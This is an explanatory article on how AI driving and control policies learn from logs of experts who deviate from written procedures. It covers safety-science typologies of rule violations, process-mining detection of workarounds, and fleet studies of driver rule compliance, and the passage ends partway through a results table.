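# AI systems that learn from skilled workers who bend the rules

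## Written procedures and how skilled people actually work

Most skilled work comes with written procedures, such as traffic law for drivers, treatment guidelines for clinicians, operating manuals for plant operators and coding standards for programmers. Skilled people often depart from these procedures, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes out of habit or haste. Their equipment records what they do, and developers train AI systems on the records. The records usually show that someone departed from the procedure but seldom show why. A system that learns from them may pick up a sound adaptation, a dangerous habit, or an act without the check that made it safe.

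A *deviation* is any act that departs from the written procedure, whether or not it is safe. Safety researchers sort deviations further by motive, but the term itself doesn't imply that the act was wrong. A *workaround* is a deviation that gets a task done when the prescribed way is blocked or slow, such as when a nurse types in a patient's number because the barcode scanner has failed. A driver who doesn't bother to signal on an empty road is also deviating, but this isn't a workaround because nothing made it hard to signal.

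A *log* is a stored record of situations and actions, such as vehicle data, a patient record, a history of valve movements or a series of code commits. *Tacit knowledge* is what a skilled person knows and uses but has not written down, and may be unable to state. An experienced driver can tell at a glance whether a gap in traffic is long enough, but few drivers could state the rule they use. A log captures this kind of knowledge only through the actions it leads to.

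### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers use the terms *work as imagined* and *work as done* to describe the gap between written procedures and practice. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines work as imagined as people's explicit or implicit assumptions about how they or others should work, and work as done as how people actually carry out a task, either on one occasion or routinely. He traces the idea to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Written procedures record only part of work as imagined, but Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward*, treat written procedures and work as imagined as the same thing.

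Hollnagel attributes the gap between written procedures and actual work mostly to where and when the procedures are written. A person who plans her own morning soon finds out where the plan was wrong and changes it. People who write procedures for others usually work somewhere else, write in advance, and have partly outdated information about the everyday job, so they learn of mistakes late or never. They also have to assume conditions in which the procedure will apply, as a rule about keeping to one's lane assumes that the lane is open.

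Health care is the extreme case. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) cites clinical guidelines of fifty or more pages for complaints as common as headache or asthma, and publicly funded health systems with more than 2,000 policies technically in force. An emergency doctor who read and applied every page for every patient would have almost no time to treat anyone. Clinicians therefore adjust how they work, and the white paper attributes both good and bad outcomes to these same everyday adjustments.

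That last claim matters for anyone training a system on records of work, because it means that a deviation is poor evidence that the work was either safe or unsafe. The white paper goes further and concludes that managers cannot achieve safety by constraining normal work. This is harder to accept, because the fifty-page guideline shows only that nobody can follow everything, not that any particular page is safe to skip. Hollnagel himself allows that firms in very regular industries, such as chip and pharmaceutical production, can hold conditions steady enough for close compliance to be worthwhile. He says of the gap between written procedures and actual work in general only that it "may or may not be problematic".

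A log is only a partial description of work as done, though it is easy to mistake for a complete one. Engineers decided beforehand which quantities to store, based on how they, like the writers of procedures, imagined the work. The log omits anything they did not think to store, even if the worker relied on it heavily.

### From a log to a policy

A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that a system uses to choose an action in a given situation. Its input is a description of the situation, called the state, and its output is an action or a set of probabilities over possible actions. For a car, the state commonly includes sensor readings or a bird's-eye view of the road, together with data on the vehicle and its context, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). The action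 is a steering, throttle or brake command, or a series of points for the car to drive through.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded expert actions. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which treats the log as a set of questions with answers: here is the state, and here is what the expert did. Training adjusts the policy until the recorded answers come out as probable as possible. Written for a log of finite length, the objective given in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) is

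$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

- $N$ is the number of recorded moments in the log, and $i$ counts through them.
- $s_i$ is the state at moment $i$, as the log describes it.
- $a_i$ is the action the expert took at that moment.
- $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, which in a neural network are its weights.
- $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle it is a probability density.
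- $\log$ is the logarithm. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and it penalises a policy heavily for giving a recorded action a probability near zero.
- $\arg\max_\theta$ means "the value of $\theta$ that makes what follows as large as possible", and $\hat{\theta}$ is that value.

The formula has no term for safety, the written procedure or the expert's reasons. If ten log entries record the same state, and the expert took one action in seven of them and another in three, the best-fitting policy gives those actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Whatever distinguished the seven cases from the three affects the policy only if the log contains it.

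*Offline reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of log, but each entry also records a reward, which is a number for how well things went at that step, and the state that came next. *Learning from the Test* (2026) describes the aim as a policy that earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The system must find this policy from the stored data alone. Developers use the method where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in health care and driving.

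Offline reinforcement learning and imitation can produce the same behaviour. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that if the people in the log already behaved as well as the reward allows, the system need only copy them. Researchers care more about the case in which the recorded behaviour is mediocre and the system should improve on it. To do that, the system must estimate the value of actions that may hardly appear in the log. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and gives them as a reason why the task is harder than ordinary supervised learning. An offline system cannot discover that it has overestimated an action by trying it. It also depends on whoever wrote the reward, since a danger left out of the reward will not count against any action.

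### A stopped truck at a double yellow line

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), an article on the driverless-taxi company's move to more assertive driving, includes an example from Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo. A car comes up behind a delivery truck that has stopped in its lane. A double yellow line separates that lane from oncoming traffic. Ludwick said a human driver would go around the truck.

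Suppose the driver does it well. She stops and sees that the courier is carrying boxes into a building, so the truck is not about to move. She edges left until she can see that the oncoming lane is empty for a long way, then pulls out, passes the truck and returns to her own side.

She should not have done so under California's written rule. The *2024 California Code* (2024) forbids driving to the left of double solid yellow lines, except as the same section permits. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* lists three exceptions: entering a carpool lane from the left, following signs to use the other side of the road because one's own side is closed or blocked, and turning left or making a U-turn across a single set of lines. A stopped truck is not among them. Ludwick's defence was that road rules can conflict, since drivers should also not obstruct traffic.

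The same manoeuvre would not be a deviation in Florida, where the *2024 Florida Statutes* exempt a driver who "safely and briefly" moves left of centre, no further than necessary, to avoid an obstruction. British drivers, whose double lines are white, may cross a solid one to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, according to the Highway Code extract *Lines and lane markings on the road*. The physical risk of passing a given truck is the same on either side of the state border, but whether the act counts as a deviation depends on how much the rule leaves to the driver's judgement.

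The line's purpose partly overlaps with what the driver checks. FHWA's *Markings* (2023), part of the US federal manual on road signs and markings, requires no-passing lines at curves and hills where drivers cannot see far enough ahead to pass. At 30 miles per hour, they must be able to see at least 500 feet. But the manual also requires double yellow lines on most undivided roads with four or more lanes, even where the view is good, and no-passing markings on the approaches to crosswalks and railway crossings. A driver cannot tell from the paint alone whether the hazard is a short view or something else, so she has to look.

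She is looking for enough clear road to get round the truck and back before an oncoming car reaches her. Roughly, a car at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet a second, so one that appears 500 feet away arrives in a little over 11 seconds. If she needs six seconds to pass the truck, she has about five to spare. But if the truck is just before a blind bend and she can see only 150 feet, a car that comes round the bend as she pulls out reaches her in under three and a half seconds, while she is still in its lane.

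The log of her successful pass would record the positions of her car and the truck, the lane markings, her speed, and her steering left and then right. It would show the empty lane only if the car stored camera or laser-scanner data. Even then, it would not record how much clear road she required, or that she would have stayed put had she seen less. Her pause to check might appear as two seconds at low speed, just as hesitation would.

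### Copy, enforce or infer

A developer with thousands of such passes on file could respond to them in three ways.

One approach is to **copy the expert**. The developer trains a policy on the log by behavioural cloning, and the car crosses at the next truck on a straight, clear road, as the drivers did. Its behaviour before a blind bend depends on whether the log records the length of the view. In the ten entries from earlier, assume that the seven crossings happened on clear roads and the three waits at blind bends. If the log records the length of the view, the policy can learn to cross on clear roads and wait at blind bends. If it doesn't, nothing in the recorded state distinguishes the two settings, and the policy gives crossing a probability of 0.7 at the bend, where every driver waited. A car that always takes the most probable action would cross there every time.

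Offline reinforcement learning on that log could do the same or worse. If the reward subtracts one point for each second of delay and far more for a crash, but the log contains no crashes, then crossing has the higher recorded reward at both trucks.

Another response is to **enforce the written rule**. The developer makes the double yellow line a *constraint*, a limit that the policy must always respect. In California the car would then wait behind both trucks. A careful driver would also wait at the bend, but on the clear road the car would hold up traffic until the courier finished. One San Francisco passenger told Bindley that a Waymo had once kept her for several minutes behind a double-parked car during a furniture delivery. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article from The Atlantic that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cross-posted, describes a more serious case in which a car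 stops abruptly for a small branch because it may not cross the line, and the human driver behind runs into it.

Most advocates of enforcement would allow some exceptions. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the mechanical engineer Chris Gerdes argues that an automated car should obey traffic law except where breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. He objects to what some in the industry call naturalistic driving, in which the car speeds because people speed. Gerdes would let the car cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist if nothing is coming. The car would presumably have to wait behind a parked truck under his principle, because it can avoid a collision by stopping. Florida's wording would let a car that enforces the law go around the truck, but its developer would first have to define "safely" in feet and seconds.

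The remaining response is to **infer the safety reasoning behind the deviation**. The developer works out what condition the drivers were respecting when they crossed, and trains the system to respect it rather than simply copy the crossing or follow the rule. The drivers plausibly crossed only when they could see enough empty road to get back in time. A car that had learned this would pass the truck on the clear road and wait at the bend, even if no driver in the log had met a truck at a bend.

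To do this, a system must infer more than the driver's goal. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* describes a method that first predicts the situation an expert is heading towards and then works out the action that leads there. In a video game, it reached 85% success from fifteen demonstrations, while behavioural cloning levelled off at around 60%. Such a method might correctly infer that the driver wants to get past the truck. But she has the same goal at the blind bend, and holds back there because she limits how she will pursue it. The developer has to infer that limit from a log that other explanations may fit equally well. If every truck that drivers passed happened to have its hazard lights flashing, a system could conclude that flashing lights were the condition for passing, and pull out at the bend when it saw them.

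## Why experts break rules, and how to tell good reasons from bad habits

To infer why someone deviated from a rule, a developer needs to know the common reasons people do so. The psychologist James Reason sorted them into four types of violation in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008). He uses *violation* mainly for a deliberate departure from a safety rule by someone who means no harm. A driver who crosses a line without noticing has deviated but has not committed a violation in this sense.

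- *Routine violations* are shortcuts that have become habits, usually where nobody punishes the shortcut or rewards compliance. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, an ethnographic study of British road-maintenance crews, describes workers who should have recorded how long they used vibrating tools, which can injure the hands. They guessed the total at the end of the day.
- *Optimising violations* serve a personal goal, such as excitement. Reason's example is mariners who relieve a dull voyage by sailing close to an approaching ship to show off their skill, which has contributed to several collisions.
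- *Necessary* or *situational violations* occur where the workplace makes the rule hard or impossible to follow. British Rail forbade shunters, who couple wagons together, to stay between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. But some coupling shackles were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. The only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them.
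- *Exceptional violations* happen in rare or unfamiliar circumstances. Two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into a pit and collapses from hydrogen sulphide fumes. His colleague knows from training that he should stay out and radio for help, but he jumps in too, and the fumes overcome him.

One type of rule-breaking can turn into another. Reason observes that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the new way easier and keep it as a habit. A shunter who once stood between wagons because the shackle was short may later do so when the shackle is long enough, and a record of the wagons' movements would look much the same in both cases. The vibration records are a worse problem for anyone training on logs, because the deviation is in the record-keeping itself.

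The type of violation doesn't determine whether the act was safe, so Reason also asks whether the rule suited the situation. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure required workers to go to the galley, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who complied died, but some divers climbed down instead and reached a rescue boat. Reason calls the divers' act a correct violation. He concedes, though, that whether a military commander's deviation counts as correct usually depends on the outcome of the battle. A worker has to choose before knowing the outcome, and a developer who labels deviations by outcome will label the lucky ones as good.

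### What workers give as their reasons

In *Not Working to Rule* (1998), the psychologist Rebecca Lawton surveyed 36 railway shunters about their rule-breaking. According to Iszatt-White's summary, Lawton found routine shortcuts, situational violations by people trying to keep a job moving in bad conditions, and exceptional responses to unusual events. She added erroneous violations, by people who lacked experience or did not understand the rule. She traced the causes to workers' attitudes, their circumstances, how well the rules worked and how well people knew them. A sample of 36 people in one trade is too small to show how common each type is elsewhere. But the erroneous type matters to developers because a log may record a violation by someone who didn't know the rule, in which case there is no safety reasoning to infer.

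Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (1998), in *Bending The Rules*, tested two explanations of violations on 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea. The first was that people break rules because of four things:

- they expect to have to bend the rules to get the work done;
- they feel skilled enough to manage without the procedure;
- they see opportunities for shortcuts;
- nobody has planned the work properly.

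These four factors accounted for 64% of the variance in how much people broke rules. The rival explanation, that people are lazy and comply only under supervision and threat of punishment, accounted for 20%. Adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67%.

The result does not show that supervision is useless, because Hudson and colleagues say that the Shell companies they studied already supervised closely, so more supervision would have changed little. The first factor, expecting to break rules, is also closely tied to the behavior it predicts, since someone who regularly breaks rules will expect to break them again. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that most deviations in an industrial log come from people who don't care.

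Another offshore survey in the same paper compared whether people had broken rules with whether they were willing to. About 34% of respondents had not broken rules recently but would have had little difficulty doing so. Only 22.5% had neither broken rules nor felt comfortable with the idea. A log with no violations may therefore come from people who would break rules as soon as they had a reason to.

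### Rules as limits and rules as guidance

Safety researchers disagree about what a rule is for. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, review research since 1986 and contrast two views. In the first, rules are fixed and comprehensive limits that an organisation imposes on workers, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and workers are experts whose competence lies largely in adapting rules to varied situations. A developer who makes an AI system enforce the written rule in effect takes the first view. The second view gives little support to copying the experts, because a system that copies them reproduces their adaptations without their judgement of when to adapt.

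The first view has historical support. In *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), which he edited with Journé, Le Coze argues that countries that tightened and enforced their safety laws got results. He adds that rules can't cover everything workers meet. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), Dekker argues that the evidence from accidents is weaker than it looks. A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But safe flights may contain just as many departures, and investigators who look only at crashes will not see them.

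Dekker describes a *double bind* for workers when something unexpected happens. An accident can follow if they stick to a procedure they should have adapted, and they are then blamed for being inflexible, or if they adapt it without knowing enough, and they are then blamed for deviating.

Dekker's example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After the crew detected smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend rapidly and suggested dumping fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, put off the decision about fuel, and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire then made the aircraft uncontrollable. Dekker does not show that a faster descent would have saved it. The pilots did not know how badly damaged the aircraft was, or whether they could land without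 dumping fuel.

People under pressure to comply with rules wait for stronger evidence before they adapt, Dekker argues, and in an emergency they may not have time to get it. If managers allow more leeway without training people to use it, more adaptations will fail. A developer who decides how readily a machine may deviate from rules faces the same trade-off, because making deviation easier reduces failures to adapt but increases failed adaptations. To reduce both, the machine has to get better at recognizing when a situation calls for deviation.

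### Four questions to ask about a deviation

A reviewer with a single deviation to judge can ask four questions:

1. Did it serve the rule's purpose?
2. Did the person check a relevant condition first?
3. Would informed peers accept it?
4. Does its safety rest on a margin that someone else also relies on?

A sound deviation gets yes to the first three and no to the last.

The divers on Piper Alpha served the purpose of the rule they broke, since mustering was meant to keep people alive. Following a rule can also defeat its purpose. Hudson and colleagues mention a procedure that said "Open and close the valve". Its writer wanted people to test the valve quickly and leave it open, as it had been before, but they followed the words and left it closed.

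The question about checking follows from Reason's remark that a violation need not hurt anyone, but an error made during one can be fatal. The driver looked for oncoming cars before she crossed the double yellow line, but the man who jumped into the pit did not test the air first.

Peers are the least reliable guide to whether a worker has a good reason to break a rule. When a violation is routine, the work group has already accepted the shortcut, and Dekker writes that unofficial methods are a mark of expertise among aircraft mechanics. A peer who is asked to judge should therefore know why the rule exists and how often the shortcut has gone wrong, and should preferably come from outside the crew.

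The fourth question matters because, according to Hudson and colleagues, people who break rules almost always assume that everyone else is following them. Before maintenance on an oil installation, workers should isolate the electricity and test for flammable gas, and each step gives some protection if the other fails. Suppose a different worker is responsible for each step, and each skips his own on one job in ten because he trusts the other. If they skip independently, they will both skip their steps on one job in a hundred. Each worker could go on like this for a long time without seeing any harm.

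Some of Iszatt-White's examples are easy to judge. The company once required hard hats on all sites, so workers had to run across three lanes of motorway carrying road signs while their hats bounced about. Little was likely to fall on them there, as they could see for themselves, and nobody else's safety depended on the hats. A construction manager called the requirement ridiculous, and the company later granted local exemptions.

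Breaking the rule that electricians work in pairs is a clear example of a bad habit. A safety adviser suspected that one of the pair often sat in the vehicle with a newspaper while the other worked in a raised basket. This defeats the purpose of the rule and leaves the colleague and the public without a lookout they depend on.

### Two cases that the questions don't settle

Standing between the wagons lets a shunter get the train coupled, but it works against the purpose of the rule, which is to keep shunters from being crushed. The shunter can check that the shackle is too short and agree a slow approach with the driver, but he can't check that the driver won't misjudge the last few feet. Workmates who do the same would probably accept the practice, but an informed peer would also know that what Reason calls an unacceptable number of shunters died between the buffers each year in British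 Rail's last years. The shunter depends on the driver's control of the engine, while the driver may be counting on the rule to keep people out of the way.

Two of the four answers count against the shunter, and two are mixed. The shared margin should probably decide the case, because one ordinary error by the driver would be fatal. But there is no agreed way to weigh the four questions, and none of them covers what the shunter should do instead. His employer has given him wagons that he cannot couple on the spot without breaking the rule, so a reviewer can conclude that he should not have broken it and still be unsure whether to blame him.

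Iszatt-White watched two men, whom she calls George and Norman, repair potholes on a bend in a busy road. George cut the surface with a power saw and wore ear defenders, so he could not hear vehicles. Norman watched the traffic and grabbed George's arm when a lorry needed to pass. Suppose George takes the ear defenders off to hear the traffic himself.

If the rule on ear defenders is meant to protect George's hearing, he defeats it by leaving them off, but if it is meant to keep him safe at work, he may serve its purpose by listening for traffic. He can check how fast the traffic is moving, though he may not hear much of it over the saw. A senior safety adviser at the company agreed that ear defenders increase the danger from traffic. The crews' approval counts for less, because Iszatt-White found that they underestimated injuries that develop slowly. George and Norman may also erode the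 safety margin they share if Norman looks away more often because he thinks George can now hear, and George keeps his head down because he thinks Norman is watching.

George would be accepting gradual damage to his hearing in return for a lower chance of a rare but fatal accident. He can't compare the two using the four questions, because he would need figures on the noise and on how often vehicles leave their lane, which a road crew is unlikely to have. Iszatt-White calls the question of how a worker should choose between complying and carefully deviating "perhaps unanswerable" when both kinds of risk occur together.

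### Finding workarounds in event logs

To use the four questions, a reviewer needs someone who was there or who knows the job well. An organisation with thousands of deviations can't investigate each one this way, so analysts choose which ones to investigate with *process mining* software, which uses event logs to show how work is done. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of steps in one case, such as one order or one hospital visit.

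The basic technique is *conformance checking*, in which software compares each trace with a model of the prescribed process. If the model puts delivery before the invoice, the software flags every trace in which the invoice comes first. The technique requires a written model, and Wijnhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* that smaller firms often don't have one.

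Another approach is to train a classifier on traces already labeled "normal" or "deviant". The labels can be crude. *Business Process Deviance Mining* (Nguyen, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) compared such methods on several logs. In one log, of hospital patients with chest pain, "deviant" meant only that the visit took more than 180 minutes, so a doctor who took longer for a good reason would have counted as deviant.

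SWORD, short for Semi-automated WORkaround Detection, needs no labels. It consists of 22 patterns that often accompany workarounds. Eight concern the order of activities, three the data entered, five the people involved and six the timing. For one timing pattern, the software calculates the usual gap between two steps and ranks traces by how far they depart from it. An expert then decides which of the most unusual traces are workarounds.

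In *Forging the LongSWORD* (2024), Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues tried the patterns at two German firms, a maker of pressure-relief equipment and a fuel distributor. Across both firms, eight patterns revealed real workarounds and 13 produced false alarms. Some false alarms arose because staff documented urgent orders afterwards, which made the timestamps wrong.

Löhr and colleagues also point out that methods looking for unusual traces miss a workaround that everyone has adopted, so drift, the gradual acceptance of riskier practice, can go undetected. They suggest also watching for changes in overall performance over time. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* follows ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a teaching hospital and finds that some stayed stable while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously.

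Effects on other people are also hard to see in a single trace. At the equipment maker, staff filled urgent orders with material they had not booked out of stock, which used up a margin their colleagues relied on. Those colleagues could no longer trust the inventory, so they ordered extra as a precaution. The record of an urgent order would not have shown these effects.

Deep learning can detect some workarounds too. Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes*, tested a neural network on four real event logs. The network worked best where the process varied little, which is not where skilled people adapt most. Löhr and colleagues note that the data included artificial additions and the training set contained workarounds labelled by hand, so the test is weaker evidence that the network can find kinds nobody has described.

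### Judging whether a deviation is desirable

None of these techniques determines whether a deviation is good. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) gives a five-step procedure for deciding this, based on 32 earlier papers and on interviews with practitioners and researchers. An analyst can stop as soon as one step gives an answer.

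Their example is a trace in which a company closes an invoice without the step "Receive Payment". The analyst first checks whether the log is wrong and finds no sign of an error. The analyst then checks the process model, which is correct and up to date, and looks for a legitimate exception, which is unlikely for such a central activity. Next, the analyst weighs the impact on compliance, the goal of the process, performance and how predictable the process remains. Skipping payment saves time, but it breaks internal rules and defeats the purpose of invoicing, so the impact is negative. Finally, the analyst considers having the software refuse to close an invoice until payment arrives. This remedy is probably worth the cost, so the company should prevent the deviation.

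If the impact had been positive, the advice would have been to make the deviation standard practice. Grohs and colleagues do not divide the steps between software and people, but their examples suggest which would go to each.

| Step | What software can do | What needs someone who knows the work |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a log error | Flag impossible sequences, such as a logout without a login | Recognise that staff entered events late |
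| Check for a model error | Show where many traces depart from the model | Say whether the model or the practice is wrong |
| Check for an exception | Filter recorded case types, such as tax payments, which have no purchase order | Recognise circumstances outside the organisation's control |
| Evaluate the impact | Count cases and calculate time and cost | Group similar deviations, foresee harm that has not yet happened, and weigh safety against speed |
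| Evaluate a reaction | Add up known costs | Find the cause and predict whether a remedy will work |

The evidence for the procedure is modest. Eight practitioners tried it on invented cases and found it natural to use, but Grohs and colleagues did not test whether the practitioners' verdicts were right. The researchers also left intent out of the procedure, because people who mean well may not foresee the consequences. The analyst therefore judges a deviation by its effects and does not have to ask whether the worker checked anything before deviating.

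The last step needs changing before anyone uses the procedure to select training data for a system that could hurt people. Its advice is to ignore a deviation, even a harmful one, if the remedy costs at least as much as it achieves. A business can reasonably tolerate a small loss that is expensive to prevent. But if a developer ignores a harmful deviation, it stays in the log and the policy learns from it.

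## Driving fleet data: what a system learns by copying drivers

Cars fitted with cameras and laser scanners record their own movements and those of the vehicles around them. Several research groups have used such recordings to measure how often people break traffic rules, since a system may copy any violation left in its training data. Their figures vary a lot because roads and drivers differ, and because each group had to turn loosely worded rules into its own tests a computer could run.

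### How often drivers break the rules

In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022), Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues analysed the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 twenty-second recordings from six US cities. They started from German law, which normally requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. To make this testable, they used the three-second rule, a recommended practice in the United States. Each vehicle's conformity score was its gap to the car ahead divided by the distance it would cover in three seconds, capped at 1. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 132 feet in three seconds, so a driver who follows at 99 feet scores 0.75.

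The average score was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers kept the full three seconds throughout, while about a fifth averaged below 0.75, so the average doesn't mean that people followed too closely 13% of the time. People kept closer to speed limits. The speed score was the limit divided by the car's speed, and it averaged 0.967. Drivers kept strictly to the limit more than 60% of the time, and scores below 0.75, which mean speeds more than a third over the limit, were rare. Bogdoll and colleagues left out vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit to exclude parked cars and traffic jams, so the speed figures describe people who had some opportunity to speed.

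Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, tested the same German distance rule on recordings of two busy merges, one in Germany and one in China. Their test works out the gap a driver needs in order to stop in time. In simplified form, for two cars that can brake equally hard, it is

$$d = v_r\,\tau + \frac{v_r^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b}$$

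- $d$ is the smallest safe gap.
- $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind, and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front.
- $\tau$ is the time the driver behind takes to react.
- $b$ is how hard both cars can brake.

When the two cars travel at the same speed, the braking terms cancel and only the reaction distance remains. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of 44 feet, or no gap at all if the test ignores reaction time. A driver 40 feet behind the next car therefore passes only if the test ignores reaction time, and she has only 0.30 of the gap that the three-second rule requires.

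When Esterle and colleagues allowed one second for reaction time, drivers broke the rule about 8% of the time at the German merge and 4% at the Chinese one. This was far more than an earlier checker had found, and the researchers attributed the difference to reaction time. The choice of denominator matters just as much. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind, but their test counts each lane change as a single instant, so these violations make up a tiny share of total driving time.

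*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) uses a cruder test. It flags any road user moving faster than 14 metres per second, about 31 mph, whatever the posted limit. Across four datasets, it flagged between 0.84% and 6.34% of tracked road users. The test would flag a car legally driving at 50 mph on a fast road but miss one speeding past a school at 30 mph. Some of the flagged speeds were close to 100 metres per second and were plainly sensor errors.

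The same study found that between 0.04% and 1.76% of vehicles crossed a solid line. A developer can learn little from this about how drivers handle the stopped truck, because most of the vehicles never had a truck in their way. It would be more useful to know what share of blocked drivers crossed, and how much clear road they had.

A developer who wants to remove violations before training must first choose which of these tests to use. The three-second rule would remove nearly half of the drivers in the Waymo data, most of whom were probably driving acceptably. A rule that assumes drivers react instantly would keep some who were only a few feet behind the car ahead.

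### How copying goes wrong

A policy trained by behavioural cloning learns only from situations that human drivers got into. Suppose it steers a few inches too far left. Careful drivers are seldom in that position, so the log has few examples of how to recover, and the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard term *covariate shift* for this mismatch between the states in the log and the states the policy reaches. The resulting build-up of mistakes is called *compounding error*.

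A short calculation shows how fast it can grow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step while the car is still in familiar situations, and assume the worst, that every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance that the first mistake has happened by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. Over a drive of $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

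At 15 decisions a second, a system makes 150 decisions in ten seconds of driving. With one mistake per thousand decisions, it would make at most about 11 wrong decisions on average, compared with 0.15 if each mistake stayed isolated. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the limit. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this quadratic kind in 2010. Real cars usually do better than the worst case because they can recover from many small errors, but they have less room to recover if the drivers in the log kept small margins.

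Drivers also behave differently from one another. If half of them stop at a stop sign and the other half roll through at 4 miles per hour, a policy trained to minimise the squared error in its speed will roll through at 2 miles per hour, which none of the drivers did and which still breaks the rule. The result can be worse with steering, because if half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

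Developers can avoid this by having the policy assign a probability to each of several separate actions. Lu and colleagues had their cloned policy choose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration. Such a policy would halt at some stop signs and roll through others in the same proportion as the drivers. As with the stopped truck, though, it would not necessarily do each at the right signs.

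Averaging also gives little weight to rare actions. *RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used driving logs for training in which hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames. A policy can brake late every time and still have a low average error.

In *causal confusion*, a system learns to respond to a cue that accompanies an action instead of to the action's cause. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described the problem in 2019, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the braking appear together in the log, so a system given a view of the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. When the system drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard had been hidden during training, the system would have had to learn when to brake from the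 view of the road.

Something similar may have happened in a 2023 public demonstration of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wanted the car to go straight at a junction. According to Vice, the left-turn light went green while the light for going straight stayed red, and the car began to move before Musk stopped it. His remedy was to train the network on more video of traffic lights. If the car had learned to go when any light turns green, more video would help only if it included enough junctions where one light is green and another is red. The system may instead have learned the right rule but matched the wrong light to its lane.

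### What copying gets right

Early experiments found that a program trained on a person's actions can perform more steadily than that person. In 1990 Donald Michie and colleagues recorded people balancing a simulated pole on a moving cart, and trained a program on the recordings. The program balanced the pole more steadily than the people had, which the researchers called the *clean-up effect*. *Learning to Fly* (1992), by Claude Sammut and colleagues, reported the same effect in autopilots built from logs of people flying a simulated light aircraft. The pilots sometimes lost concentration and had to make corrections. These followed no consistent pattern, so the learning program discarded most of them and kept the pilot's general way of flying.

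The effect should carry over to cars, so a clone need not copy each driver's wobbles and lapses of attention. But averaging removes random errors, not shared habits. Training may well treat rolling through a stop sign as noise if one driver in a hundred does it, but the clone will do it too if almost all of them do.

People also follow conventions that are hard to write down as a reward. Lu and colleagues trained one policy without human examples, using only reinforcement learning with penalties for hitting things or leaving the road. It swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one simulated scene, it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Drivers behind expect a car to keep moving there, and that information is in every human log but was not in the penalties.

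### Adding a penalty for collisions

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, combined the two methods. Their data came from more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely a planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. The researchers then trained policies to imitate the drivers and to avoid a simple penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or too near the edge of the road.

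The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. A failure is a scene where the car hits something or leaves the road. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in a simulator during training and learns to keep its whole route close to human driving. This reduces compounding error.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
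|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
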